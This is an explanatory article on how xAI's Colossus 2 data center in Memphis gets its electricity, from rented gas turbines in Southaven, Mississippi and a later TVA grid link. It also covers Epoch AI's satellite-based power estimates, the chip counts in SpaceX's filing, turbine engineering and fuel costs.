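# How xAI powers the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis

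## What is Colossus 2, and who supplies its electricity?

Colossus 2 is a data center in the Whitehaven area of Memphis, Tennessee. The company xAI uses it to train its chatbot, Grok, and rents part of it to other AI developers. The building, a converted warehouse of about a million square feet, holds several hundred thousand graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in modern AI. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, announced it in January 2026 as the first gigawatt-scale training cluster (a set of chips that work together on one model).

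Until late 2026, xAI generated nearly all of the site's electricity itself by burning natural gas at a plant just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In late November 2026, the site connected to the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federal utility.

### Watts, watt-hours and three ways of counting

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a machine uses or produces electricity. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, a megawatt a million, and a gigawatt a billion. An Nvidia H100, the chip that xAI first installed in Memphis, draws at least 700 watts, as Tom's Hardware noted in 2024. A hundred thousand of them need at least 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers, the network or the cooling. The newer chips at Colossus 2 come in racks of 72, and each rack draws roughly 130 kilowatts, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, a survey of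 the company's Memphis-area sites.

Energy is power multiplied by time, so one megawatt for one hour is one megawatt-hour. Wires, substations and turbines have to be big enough for the power, while fuel use depends on the energy. Batteries are rated for both power and energy. Each of the large Tesla batteries that xAI uses can deliver roughly 2 megawatts and stores a little over 3.9 megawatt-hours, so it lasts about two hours at full output.

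Memphis's utility, MLGW (2007), reported a record demand of 3,484.1 megawatts during a heat wave in August 2007. 512 Pixels' *Musk Confirms Second Memphis xAI Site Could Use One Gigawatt of Power* reports that the local newspaper still gave the maximum as 3,500 megawatts when Musk confirmed his gigawatt plan for the second site. One gigawatt is about 29 percent of that peak. In winter, when the utility's customers use only 1,700 to 1,800 megawatts, it would be more than half of their demand.

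Megawatt figures for Colossus 2 often refer to different things. *IT power* is the electricity that the servers, storage and network equipment use. *Facility power* also includes cooling and electrical losses, and is what the generators or the grid must deliver. *Installed capacity* is the most that a set of generators could produce together. Their actual output is lower, partly because an owner with no grid to fall back on needs spare generators for breakdowns and maintenance.

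A power plant's installed capacity can be much larger than the IT power of the data centers it feeds. Measured AI puts the IT power of the two data centers that the Southaven plant feeds at about 700 megawatts in the spring of 2026. The plant's installed capacity had reached about 1,775 megawatts by July, according to Gaffney's *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* in Scientific American. Some of the difference comes from cooling, losses and spare machines, and some from the capacity figure being a few months later. Bavto (2026) similarly compared SpaceX's plans for about 15 gigawatts of power plants with the 9.9 gigawatts of data centers now operating in Northern Virginia, and warned that the comparison is only "directional" because the first figure counts generators and the second counts IT load.

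### The sites and the companies

Four properties matter, and Measured AI gives the fullest account of them.

| Site | Address | Earlier use | xAI subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 3231 Paul R. Lowry Road, Memphis | Electrolux appliance factory | CTC Property |
| Colossus 2 | 5420 Tulane Road, Memphis | Distribution warehouse | CTC Property |
| Colossus 3 | 2400 Stateline Road West, Southaven | GXO Logistics warehouse | MZX Tech |
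| Southaven plant | 2875 Stanton Road South, Southaven | Duke Energy power station | MZX Tech |

Colossus 2 and Colossus 3 are a few hundred feet apart, on opposite sides of the state border. The Southaven plant, about 0.9 miles from Colossus 3, powers both. Colossus 1 is a little over 8 miles away, in an industrial park in southwest Memphis, and has its own power supply. xAI has also put batteries and a substation on two parcels it owns on Tulane Road, next to the warehouse. The substation switches electricity between lines and changes its voltage.

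xAI calls the Tulane Road building MACROHARD and the Southaven data center MACROHARDRR, but some writers treat the two as one site. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-data firm Cleanview, gives Colossus 2 roughly 550,000 GPUs. Measured AI counts about 350,000 there and 200,000 at Colossus 3, which adds up to the same total. TVA's Southaven Combined Cycle Plant, a gas plant nearby, is unrelated to xAI's turbines. Lockwood's notes on the Colossus machines list the plant at 802 megawatts.

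SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI effective February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its sale of shares to the public. Reporters have since used "SpaceXAI" or "SpaceX" to refer to the same AI business. In a passage of the share-sale filing that Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX says it is training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 and renting capacity there and at Colossus 1 to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

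MZX Tech, a wholly owned xAI subsidiary, owns the Southaven site and operates the power plant there. Both companies are defendants in the lawsuit over the plant's turbines. MZX Tech's sister company, CTC Property, bought the Tulane Road site and is the utility's customer of record at Colossus 1. xAI rents many of the turbines through Stateline Power, a joint venture in which the rental company Solaris Energy Infrastructure holds 50.1 percent and xAI holds the rest.

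### TVA, MLGW and MDEQ

TVA generates and transmits electricity for about 10 million people in seven states, and sells it wholesale to local utilities. The largest of these is Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), which is owned by the city and distributes power to about 440,000 customers. A big industrial customer in Memphis normally deals with MLGW, but TVA's board must approve any supply of more than 100 megawatts of firm power, meaning power that the utility commits to have available.

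MLGW also has limited ability to refuse customers. Its *xAi Project Quick Facts*, a sheet about Colossus 1, says the law forbids the utility to deny service that a customer can reasonably demand. TVA could cancel its contract to supply MLGW if it found that MLGW had discriminated between customers. MLGW can still set conditions that protect grid reliability for everyone else.

The third body is the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ), which handles air permits for the Southaven plant. MDEQ decides what the plant's generators may emit because they are in Mississippi, although the computers they were first meant to power are in Tennessee. The Shelby County Health Department handles air permits in Memphis.

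For most of the site's history, neither utility supplied the computers at Colossus 2. MLGW (2025) said in July 2025 that it was delivering around half a megawatt to 5420 Tulane Road under an ordinary service agreement, and nothing to the supercomputer. Cleanview cites a May 2025 document in which MLGW was studying options from 260 megawatts to 1.1 gigawatts for the site, but xAI had not submitted a final request. The site lacked grid power in 2025 partly because xAI had decided not to organize the project around the utilities' schedule.

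### Colossus 1 set the pattern

xAI had worked this way once already. In 2024 it took over the empty Electrolux factory because the shell was standing and work inside could start at once. The electricity was another matter. In July 2024 the site had 8 megawatts of grid power, according to Lockwood. The analyst Dylan Patel, whom Tom's Hardware cited that summer, put the draw at 7 megawatts, enough for around 4,000 GPUs. xAI planned to run 100,000.

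MLGW could offer a modest increase quickly. It planned to upgrade the old factory's substation to 50 megawatts by August 1, at a cost that WREG, a Memphis television station, reported as $760,000; xAI was to pay for the upgrades. xAI wanted 150 megawatts, however, and for that MLGW listed four requirements:

- approval by TVA's board;
- a new substation beside the factory;
- $1.7 million of work on a transmission line;
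- xAI's enrollment in a program under which it would cut its use of grid power when supply ran short, which utilities call curtailment or demand response.

xAI filled the gap with gas. It had 14 mobile generators on site in the summer of 2024. By the end of March 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal group that opposes the turbines, had counted about 35 from the air, with a combined capacity of some 421 megawatts. Most had no permit, and a dispute with the county and the company followed.

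TVA's board approved the 150 megawatts on November 7, 2024, over objections. According to Data Center Dynamics, SELC had argued in a letter that this much power could serve 100,000 homes and would take 5 percent of MLGW's daily load. According to Tom's Hardware, MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, answered that the load was within the utility's peak forecast and that the utility could buy more power from TVA if needed.

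The approved power did not arrive immediately. In January 2025 the temporary generators were still running, and xAI was already talking about a million GPUs. *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk’s lofty...* (Mathews, 2025) quotes McGowen's reply to the city council about how much energy Memphis could provide: "It is a physics problem, not a political problem."

The 150 megawatts began flowing on May 1, 2025, through a new substation that xAI built for about $35 million. xAI recovers that money through credits on its monthly bill, and MLGW then takes ownership of the substation. TVA's board approved up to 150 megawatts more in February 2026. xAI removed the temporary turbines as grid power arrived, and Cleanview counted 12 turbines still at the site in satellite images from May 2026.

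Colossus 2 repeated the sequence on a larger scale. The building started with even less grid power, used dozens of generators, and was connected to the grid about 20 months after the purchase. The generators also moved to another state. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) infers that this move was a response to the opposition in Memphis, which fits the order of events.

### Why speed mattered more than cost

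Electricity from small gas turbines costs more than electricity from the grid. xAI accepted the extra cost because an idle data center earns nothing, while a working one can earn far more than its power bill. In September 2026, Gaffney reported Cleanview's estimate that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. *Bypassing the Grid*, the Cleanview study by Thomas behind that figure, scales it up to $10 billion to $12 billion a year for a gigawatt. At that rate, opening a large site even a few years early could be worth tens of billions of dollars.

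Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* (2026) uses disclosed company contracts to reach a similar estimate of $9 million to $25 million in revenue per megawatt a year. It puts power from on-site gas engines at $125 per megawatt-hour, compared with $66 from the grid. A data center drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so on-site gas would cost a little over $500 million more. That is about two and a half weeks of revenue on Cleanview's figures, so on-site gas would cover its extra cost for the first year if it brought the opening forward by more than that.

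xAI's own contracts point higher still. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for about 325,000 GPUs. Measured AI counts about 770,000 GPUs and 1 gigawatt of IT power across the three data centers. If Anthropic's chips draw a proportional share, xAI collects roughly $35 million per megawatt a year from that customer. This is a crude calculation, and either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data center business, goes much further and suggests that selling the output of AI models can yield $100 billion per gigawatt a year, against about $5 billion to build the power plant. That looks like a best case, and it counts what the final users pay, where the other estimates mostly count rent.

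These figures are all for revenue. They overstate the profit lost to a month's delay, because a company must also pay for the chips, which cost far more than the generators. The overstatement is limited, though, because once xAI has committed to buying the chips, it owes the money whether or not they have power.

A more serious difficulty is that xAI had almost no outside revenue when it chose Southaven in 2025, as Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues pointed out at the time. It was hurrying to train better models than its rivals and betting that paying customers would follow. The large rental contracts came only in the spring of 2026. The calculation also covers only xAI's costs, while much of the later dispute is about the burden on the plant's neighbors.

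### Timeline

- March 7, 2025: xAI buys the Tulane Road warehouse and two adjacent sites, by the account of Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Measured AI dates the sale to February 26 and gives the price as $79.9 million.
- July 16, 2025: MZX Tech acquires the former Duke Energy site in Southaven.
- July 29, 2025: MDEQ tells the company that trailer-mounted turbines need no air permit if they stay for less than a year.
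- January 2026: Colossus 2 comes online.
- February 2, 2026: SpaceX acquires xAI.
- March 2026: MDEQ grants an air permit for 41 permanent turbines, about 1.2 gigawatts in all.
- April 2026: the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sues over the temporary turbines.
- June 15, 2026: the US Department of Justice asks the court to let it intervene and to dismiss the suit.
- July 2026: Mississippi regulators count 69 temporary turbines at the Southaven plant.
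- November 29, 2026: Musk writes that a 500-kilovolt link to TVA will bring Colossus 2 almost 1 gigawatt more power. TVA had given no figure of its own by then, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).
- November 30, 2026: The Daily Memphian reports, in *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid*, that the link is official.

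## How much power does Colossus 2 use?

By late October 2026, Colossus 2 could draw about 1,680 megawatts, almost half of Memphis's record demand. Of that, 1,246 megawatts was IT power. Both figures are estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that sizes AI data centers largely from satellite images and ranks Colossus 2 as the largest it knows of. Winer (2026), in *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*, reports Epoch's estimate of the total and traces the IT figure to images from October 28.

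These estimates are for the most power the site can draw, and it may draw less on an ordinary day. They also cover more than the Tulane Road building. Epoch treats nearby buildings with the same owner or operator as one data center, using a distance of 10 kilometers as a rule of thumb. By that rule, Colossus 2 includes the Southaven building that Measured AI calls Colossus 3, but not Colossus 1, which is about 13 kilometers away.

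### The gigawatt claim of January 2026

On January 17, 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational, called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and promised an upgrade to 1.5 gigawatts in April. Two days later, Epoch posted a satellite image of the site and put its cooling capacity at about 350 megawatts, too little to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power even in winter. Epoch expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, reproduces both posts.

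Cooling capacity indicates how much power the servers can use, because nearly all of that power turns into heat. If the cooling equipment can remove only 350 megawatts of heat, the servers cannot run at a gigawatt for long, no matter how many turbines there are across the state line.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), a dated history of the site, later gave a still lower estimate for the same month, 239 megawatts of IT power on January 13. This is the load of the servers that Epoch believes were running, whereas the 350 megawatts was the amount of heat the installed cooling equipment could remove. xAI had added chillers and a large bank of fans since October, but Epoch dates the next cluster of chips to its April 6 image.

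In November 2025, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch expected Colossus 2 to pass a gigawatt of facility power in February 2026. Its later estimates put this between April 6 and June 15, later than it first expected but consistent with the revised forecast of May. IT power alone passed a gigawatt between mid-June and late October. Musk's claim was therefore three to five months early if he meant the whole facility, and five to nine months early if he meant only the computers.

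### Estimating power from satellite images

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. Obtain images sharp enough to show individual fans (30 centimeters per pixel or finer) and identify the type of cooling equipment.
2. Count the units, and measure their fans and the floor space they take up.
3. Convert those measurements into heat removed per unit, using a statistical fit to the specifications of hundreds of commercial products.
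4. Multiply by the number of units, then divide by a "cooling overhead", since the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. The result is IT power.
5. Multiply IT power by the peak power usage effectiveness (peak PUE), the ratio of facility power to IT power at full capacity. The result is facility power.

Epoch's image of Colossus 2 from September 8, 2025 shows 121 air-cooled chillers, which Epoch estimated could support 200 megawatts, or about 1.65 megawatts each. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had counted 119 chillers on August 22 and also estimated about 200 megawatts, enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. In its 2026 share-sale filing, SpaceX said the first cluster had approximately 110,000 GB200s.

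Outsiders can also estimate power use from the number of chips, if they can find it. Epoch multiplies that number by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to cover other IT equipment. It considers this method more reliable than counting fans. Generator capacity provides a third check at a site with no grid supply, because it must be at least as large as the facility power.

The cooling method can be inaccurate, partly because the same chiller removes more or less heat depending on how its owner runs it. Product specifications allow for an error of up to a factor of two in either direction, but Epoch's actual errors have been smaller. For a Google building in Omaha, the model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling for seven towers, and the water flow in the permit works out to about 212. Where Epoch had another reference value for a site's IT power, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent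 of it. These comparisons make the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because Epoch tuned it on the same reference data. Epoch expects about four in five of its IT power figures to be off by no more than a factor of 1.4 in either direction, which gives a range of 890 to 1,740 megawatts for the October figure of 1,246 megawatts.

Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause larger errors. Epoch once applied its formula for cooling towers to a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which Colossus 2 also has. The timing is also uncertain, because Epoch's high-resolution images of the site are weeks or months apart and a finished row of fans may not be running yet. Epoch uses drone footage and company statements to narrow down the timing.

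None of these errors is large enough to make the January claim true. Even if Epoch had understated the cooling by the full factor of two, the site would have had only 700 megawatts of cooling.

### The chip counts in SpaceX's filing

The best evidence on chips is SpaceX's own *S-1/A*, an amended version of its share-sale filing, which gives the number of chips and the "compute power" for each stage of Colossus 2. Dividing the compute power by the number of chips gives the power per chip.

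| Stage | Chips | Compute power | Power per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | about 110,000 GB200 | about 210 MW | 1.9 kW |
| Second cluster | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 2.0 kW |
| Next phase (still to come at the time of the filing) | at least 220,000 GB300 | over 400 MW | about 1.8 kW |
| Total | at least 440,000 | over 830 MW | about 1.9 kW |

The slightly lower figure for the last phase probably means nothing, since both of its inputs are minimums.

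SpaceX does not define "compute power" in that passage. Epoch interprets it as GPU server power, which is the electricity used by the servers that hold the AI chips, excluding cooling and other IT equipment. The arithmetic supports this reading. At 1.9 kilowatts per chip, a rack of 72 chips would draw about 137 kilowatts, close to the roughly 130 kilowatts that Measured AI gives for these racks. The same arithmetic shows that the 110,000 must be single GPUs, although "GB200" strictly refers to a module with two GPUs. A rack holds only 36 modules, so if SpaceX had been counting modules, each rack would draw less than 70 kilowatts.

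For comparison, SpaceX says the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. A GB200 chip draws nearly 50% more, and Epoch estimates that it has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s.

Epoch's estimates of IT power through June 15, 2026 are SpaceX's own figures multiplied by 1.14 to allow for the other IT equipment. This turns 210 megawatts into 239 for January, 430 into 490 for April, and 830 into 946 for June 15. Epoch used the satellite images to date each stage and to check that the site could support it.

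In June, that check roughly supported Epoch's estimate of 946 megawatts. Epoch calculated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the turbines about 900. These figures are 10 and 5 percent below the estimate, well within the method's margin of error. An estimate that didn't rely on SpaceX's numbers would therefore be only slightly lower than Epoch's.

SpaceX's figures are also evidence against Musk's January post. The first two clusters total 430 megawatts. SpaceX does report "approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power" in the filing, but that figure covers Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together, as of March 31. Musk was most likely describing the site as planned. At 1.9 to 2.0 kilowatts each, the 550,000 chips in Epoch's rebuttal would need 1,050 to 1,100 megawatts, so "gigawatt" is about right for the full design, but it was wrong for what was already operating.

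### From IT power to facility power

By default, Epoch assumes a peak PUE (the ratio of facility power to IT power) of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Colossus 2's IT power was 946 megawatts on June 15, so these ratios give a facility power of 1,135 to 1,324 megawatts. Epoch's October figures for IT and facility power at Colossus 2 imply a ratio of about 1.35, which would put facility power on June 15 at roughly 1,280 megawatts.

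Cleanview counted about 59 temporary turbines in mid-May, totaling about 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. If every chip had run at full power in June, xAI would have needed to run nearly all of those turbines at full output, leaving almost no spares. Either xAI had added turbines by then, the site ran below its capacity, or the estimate is somewhat high.

The table shows each step of the calculation. The facility range uses peak PUEs of 1.2 and 1.4. In the last two rows, the server figure is Epoch's IT power divided by 1.14.

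| Date | GPU server power | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 210 MW | 239 MW | 290–335 MW |
| January 13, 2026 | 210 MW | 239 MW | 290–335 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | 430 MW | 490 MW | 590–690 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | 830 MW | 946 MW | 1,135–1,325 MW |
| October 28, 2026 | 1,090 MW | 1,246 MW | 1,495–1,745 MW |
| Early 2027 (projected) | 1,560 MW | 1,776 MW | 2,130–2,485 MW |

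These figures are all peaks. Cooling takes the most electricity on hot summer days, so the average ratio over a year is somewhat lower than the peak ratio. Chips that are idle or waiting for data also draw less than their rated power.

### Growth into 2027

In August 2026, Epoch projected that IT power would reach 1,531 megawatts in the first quarter of 2027. It expected xAI to finish a third building in late February. It foresaw only about 1,390 megawatts of permanent cooling, so it assumed xAI would bring in mobile coolers for the rest.

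Construction went faster than that. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated November 6, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana at 1,037. Epoch then updated its entry for the site using the October 28 images, in which it counted three buildings as operational, four months earlier than it had projected. According to Winer, Epoch now estimates that the site has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s. If the new chips are like the old ones, that is about 580,000 chips, up from 440,000 in June. The projection for early 2027 has risen to 1,776 megawatts.

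On December 6, 2026, Musk replied to a post that quoted the 1,246-megawatt figure, writing that Colossus 2 "will be ~double that number within ~30 days." Winer calculates that this would be about 2.5 gigawatts of IT power, and notes that Musk didn't give a specific date or say which buildings would come online.

The chips for such a jump may exist. Another 1,246 megawatts of IT power would take roughly 550,000 GB300s. Morales (2026) reported in September, in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, that the company planned to add more than that before the end of 2026. Some of those GPUs must already be counted in the October figure, and others may have gone elsewhere.

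Electricity looks like the harder part. At a facility-to-IT power ratio of 1.35, doubling the IT power would add about 1,680 megawatts to the facility's demand. Musk says the new TVA link will bring almost 1 gigawatt. Even if none of that replaced power from the turbines, it would support about 740 megawatts more IT power, for a total of around 2 gigawatts. xAI would have to get the rest from more turbines or from generating capacity it has not been using. Musk's dates have also been unreliable. He promised 1.5 gigawatts for April, but Epoch estimates that the site was still short of that in mid-June, even with cooling and losses included.

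Analysts at SemiAnalysis are more confident in xAI's speed. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) expect Colossus 2 to add nearly 2 gigawatts in just under a year. They report that xAI put up a new Memphis building, MiniHard, in about five months, and they expect another, just south of the state line, to take about four. At this pace, construction can easily get ahead of a forecast based on old images. But a finished building still needs electricity, and the analysts say the power supply for these sites is "often identified mid-flight".

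### Chips waiting for power

This raises the question of whether xAI has installed chips that it cannot yet run. SpaceX's quarterly "nameplate compute draw" helps answer this. It is the number of GPUs installed across all of the company's data centers at the end of the quarter, multiplied by their power draw. It excludes cooling and electrical losses, and SpaceX states that it does not represent actual consumption. The figure was 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March 2026 and 1.4 gigawatts in the second-quarter report, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. By September 30 it had reached 1.7 gigawatts, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026).

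Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at 340 megawatts of IT power, or about 300 megawatts of server power. Subtracting that gives a rough figure for the chips installed at Colossus 2, which can be compared with Epoch's estimate of the chips in operation.

| End of quarter | Company total | Without Colossus 1 | Epoch's server power for Colossus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1,000 MW | 700 MW | 430 MW (April 6) | 270 MW |
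| June 2026 | 1,400 MW | 1,100 MW | 830 MW (June 15) | 270 MW |
| September 2026 | 1,700 MW | 1,400 MW | 1,090 MW (October 28) | 310 MW |

By this calculation, xAI had around 140,000 to 160,000 more chips installed in each of three quarters than Epoch counted as running. The calculation could easily be wrong, because SpaceX rounds to the nearest 100 megawatts and Epoch's uncertainty is larger than the difference. If SpaceX's power per chip includes a share of network and storage equipment, its figure should be compared with IT power, and the difference shrinks to 170 megawatts in March and about 110 in the later quarters. Any chips that SpaceX keeps at other sites would shrink it further.

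Even if the gap is real, it doesn't have to mean a shortage of electricity. A company that adds chips every month will always have some it has installed but not yet switched on. The March gap is probably mostly chips from the third stage, which Epoch counted as running by June.

Two other reports deal more directly with power. Morales wrote in September that the company was building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring its systems "fully online", which implies that they were not fully online then. Knuhtsen and colleagues compare the more than 9 gigawatts of data centers that Musk's companies are bringing online with the power those companies control, which they put at just over 8 gigawatts. That comparison mostly covers sites still under construction, so it is better evidence of a future shortage than of idle chips in Memphis.

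## How do gas turbines in Mississippi power a data center in Memphis?

xAI burns natural gas in dozens of turbines at the Southaven plant, and power lines roughly a mile long carry the electricity over the state border to Colossus 2. Many of the turbines are temporary, portable machines that the company rents; there were 69 of these in July 2026. Permanent turbines have since begun to run there too, including eight converted jet engines.

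### From the pipeline to the chips

The gas arrives by pipeline. xAI built on the site of a closed power station, which probably saved time, because such sites often have a gas pipeline and heavy power lines close by. From there, the energy reaches the chips in six steps:

1. A compressor at the front of the turbine draws in outside air and squeezes it to something like 15 to 30 times atmospheric pressure.
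2. The gas burns in the compressed air, at well over 1,000 degrees Celsius.
3. The hot gas expands through rows of blades and turns a shaft. More than half of this power goes straight back into driving the compressor, and the rest drives the generator.
4. In the generator, a magnet spins inside coils of wire and produces alternating current, typically at about 13,800 volts. The current completes 60 cycles a second, the US standard.
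5. Transformers raise the voltage for the trip to the data center. Other transformers near the computers lower it to a few hundred volts.
6. Power supplies in the server racks convert the electricity to direct current at around 50 volts, and components beside the chips reduce that to about one volt.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues noticed the cross-border arrangement because satellite images showed that the Memphis site had chillers but no turbines or substation in August 2025. They found the turbines in Southaven, and medium-voltage lines connecting the two sites.

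Medium voltage usually means up to about 35,000 volts, far less than utilities use over long distances. Delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes a larger current, and the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current. Power plants produce three-phase alternating current, so the current in each wire is the power divided by the voltage and by the square root of three. At 34,500 volts, a common medium voltage, 300 megawatts takes about 5,000 amps, or five overhead circuits if each can carry 1,000 amps.

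This is practical over a mile, and the whole facility needed about 300 megawatts in January 2026. A gigawatt would take 17 such circuits, and the 1,680 megawatts that Epoch AI estimates for October would take 28 or 29. At 161,000 volts, which TVA uses for much of its regional network, a gigawatt requires only about 3,600 amps. xAI has therefore almost certainly added many circuits since 2025 or moved to a higher voltage.

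### Simple-cycle and combined-cycle plants

The Southaven turbines run in a *simple cycle*, which means the exhaust goes up a stack after passing through the blades. The exhaust is still around 500 degrees Celsius, so it carries away most of the fuel's energy. A simple-cycle turbine typically turns about 35 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity.

A *combined-cycle* plant uses its gas turbine's exhaust to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine. This produces more electricity from the same fuel and can raise the plant's efficiency to about 55 percent. TVA's plant in Southaven, which is unrelated to xAI, is a combined-cycle plant.

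A combined-cycle plant normally takes two years or more to build, even after the owner has the turbines and the permits, because it also needs a boiler, a steam turbine and equipment to condense the steam. A portable simple-cycle unit arrives largely assembled, and a crew can connect it to the gas supply and the electrical system and test it in weeks. xAI can also start each unit as it arrives, stop it when demand falls and return it when the rental ends.

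Owners can sometimes add a steam system to simple-cycle turbines later. On an investor call in August 2026, Bill Zartler, who co-leads the turbine rental company Solaris Energy Infrastructure, said Solaris was evaluating small steam generators that would use its turbines' waste heat. The transcript, *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), contains no commitment to build one at Southaven or elsewhere.

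### Industrial turbines and converted jet engines

Many turbines of the kind xAI uses come from Solar Turbines, a subsidiary of the machinery maker Caterpillar. Despite the company's name, its turbines burn gas or liquid fuel. The two relevant sizes are about 16 megawatts, which fits on trailers, and roughly 35 megawatts. Both are industrial turbines, designed from the start for use on the ground.

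An *aeroderivative* turbine is a jet engine adapted to drive a generator. A jet engine has a compressor, a combustor and a turbine, and on most airliners much of its power turns a large fan that pushes air backward. To convert one, engineers remove the fan, connect the shaft to a generator and replace the fuel system with one for natural gas. Aeroderivative turbines are light for their power, start within minutes and are fairly efficient for simple-cycle machines.

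By early November 2026, xAI had eight converted jet engines in use in Mississippi, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*, which relays a New York Times report. *xAI's Jet Engine-Powered Data Center Has Experts Raising The Alarm* (Greenbaum, 2026) identifies the supplier as ProEnergy, which converts engines from retired aircraft. It also cites a federal Energy Information Administration figure of 48 megawatts per engine at data centers in Texas. If xAI's engines have the same capacity, the eight total 384 megawatts.

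Utilities have used aeroderivative turbines for decades, mainly to meet short peaks in demand, so Greenbaum's term for them, "makeshift generators", is a little unfair. The rush to convert used aircraft engines for data centers is new, and it is happening because new turbines are hard to get. In March 2026, Solaris bought 30 places in manufacturers' delivery queues, for about 500 megawatts of turbines. The first are due in early 2027 and the last in 2029, according to MarketBeat's *Solaris Energy Infrastructure Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

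### The gas needed for one gigawatt

The following calculation gives the fuel needed to generate one gigawatt for a day at 35 percent efficiency, measured against all the heat in the gas. Manufacturers usually quote a higher efficiency for the same machine because they leave out the heat that escapes in water vapor.

1. Heat input is 1 gigawatt ÷ 0.35, or 2.86 gigawatts. The other 1.86 gigawatts leave the plant as waste heat.
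2. Over 24 hours, this comes to 68.6 gigawatt-hours of heat.
3. A gigawatt-hour is 3.412 billion British thermal units (Btu), the unit in which Americans buy gas, so the plant burns about 234 billion Btu a day.
4. A cubic foot of pipeline gas holds about 1,037 Btu. The daily volume is therefore about 226 million cubic feet, or 6.4 million cubic meters.

A combined-cycle plant with 55 percent efficiency would need about 144 million cubic feet of gas to generate the same amount of electricity. Southaven had 1,775 megawatts of turbines in July 2026. Running them all at full output would burn about 400 million cubic feet a day, although the plant is unlikely ever to do that.

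At an illustrative price of $4 per million Btu, the gas for one gigawatt costs about $340 million a year in the simple-cycle plant and $220 million in the combined-cycle plant. By Cleanview's estimate, the difference of roughly $120 million equals about four days of revenue for a gigawatt data center, so the first year's fuel savings would not have made up for even a week's delay. Burning the extra gas also emits more carbon dioxide, which this comparison does not include.

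### Renting from Solaris

xAI got its turbines quickly by renting them, and its best-documented supplier is Solaris. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that about 400 of Solaris's 600 megawatts of turbines were already serving xAI. Solaris had also contracted to provide 1,140 megawatts in the longer term: about 240 at Colossus 1 and 900 through Stateline Power, its joint venture with xAI. That was 67 percent of Solaris's order book at the time.

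The two companies formed Stateline on April 28, 2025, about seven weeks after xAI bought the Memphis warehouse and 11 weeks before it acquired the Southaven site. The terms appear in Solaris Energy Infrastructure's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter that ended on March 31. Stateline buys the equipment and rents it to MZX Tech, which holds xAI's 49.9 percent stake in the venture. The lease on each set of equipment starts only after crews finish installing and testing it.

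Stateline pays for the equipment partly with a loan it took out in May 2025 and draws on in stages. It owed $257.7 million at the end of March 2026, up from $184 million three months earlier. Over the same quarter, the value of its equipment rose from $354.9 million to $449.5 million. The lenders have no claim on the rest of Solaris, and the most Solaris can lose is the $86.4 million it has invested in the venture.

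At the end of 2025, Stateline had committed to another $304.1 million of purchases, according to edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a copy of a note from Solaris's annual report. Together with the equipment it already had, the total is about $660 million. If that covers everything the venture needs for 900 megawatts, the equipment costs about $730 per kilowatt, not counting MZX Tech's own spending on the site.

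No Stateline lease had begun by March 31, 2026, so none of this equipment was earning rent. The turbines that powered Colossus 2 until then must therefore have come under other agreements. Solaris's executives drew the same distinction in April, describing the 900-megawatt venture as still under development and forecasting a shift "from temporary to permanent" power at the project. In August they expected Stateline's turbines to start up in growing numbers during the fourth quarter.

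Solaris has since rented out more capacity, averaging about 780 megawatts across all customers in the fourth quarter of 2025, as Solaris Energy Infrastructure (2026) reported in February, and 950 megawatts in the second quarter of 2026. Solaris rents some of this equipment from other companies. It spent $31.1 million on these rentals in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $8.7 million a year earlier, so some of the Southaven turbines it rents to xAI may belong to another company.

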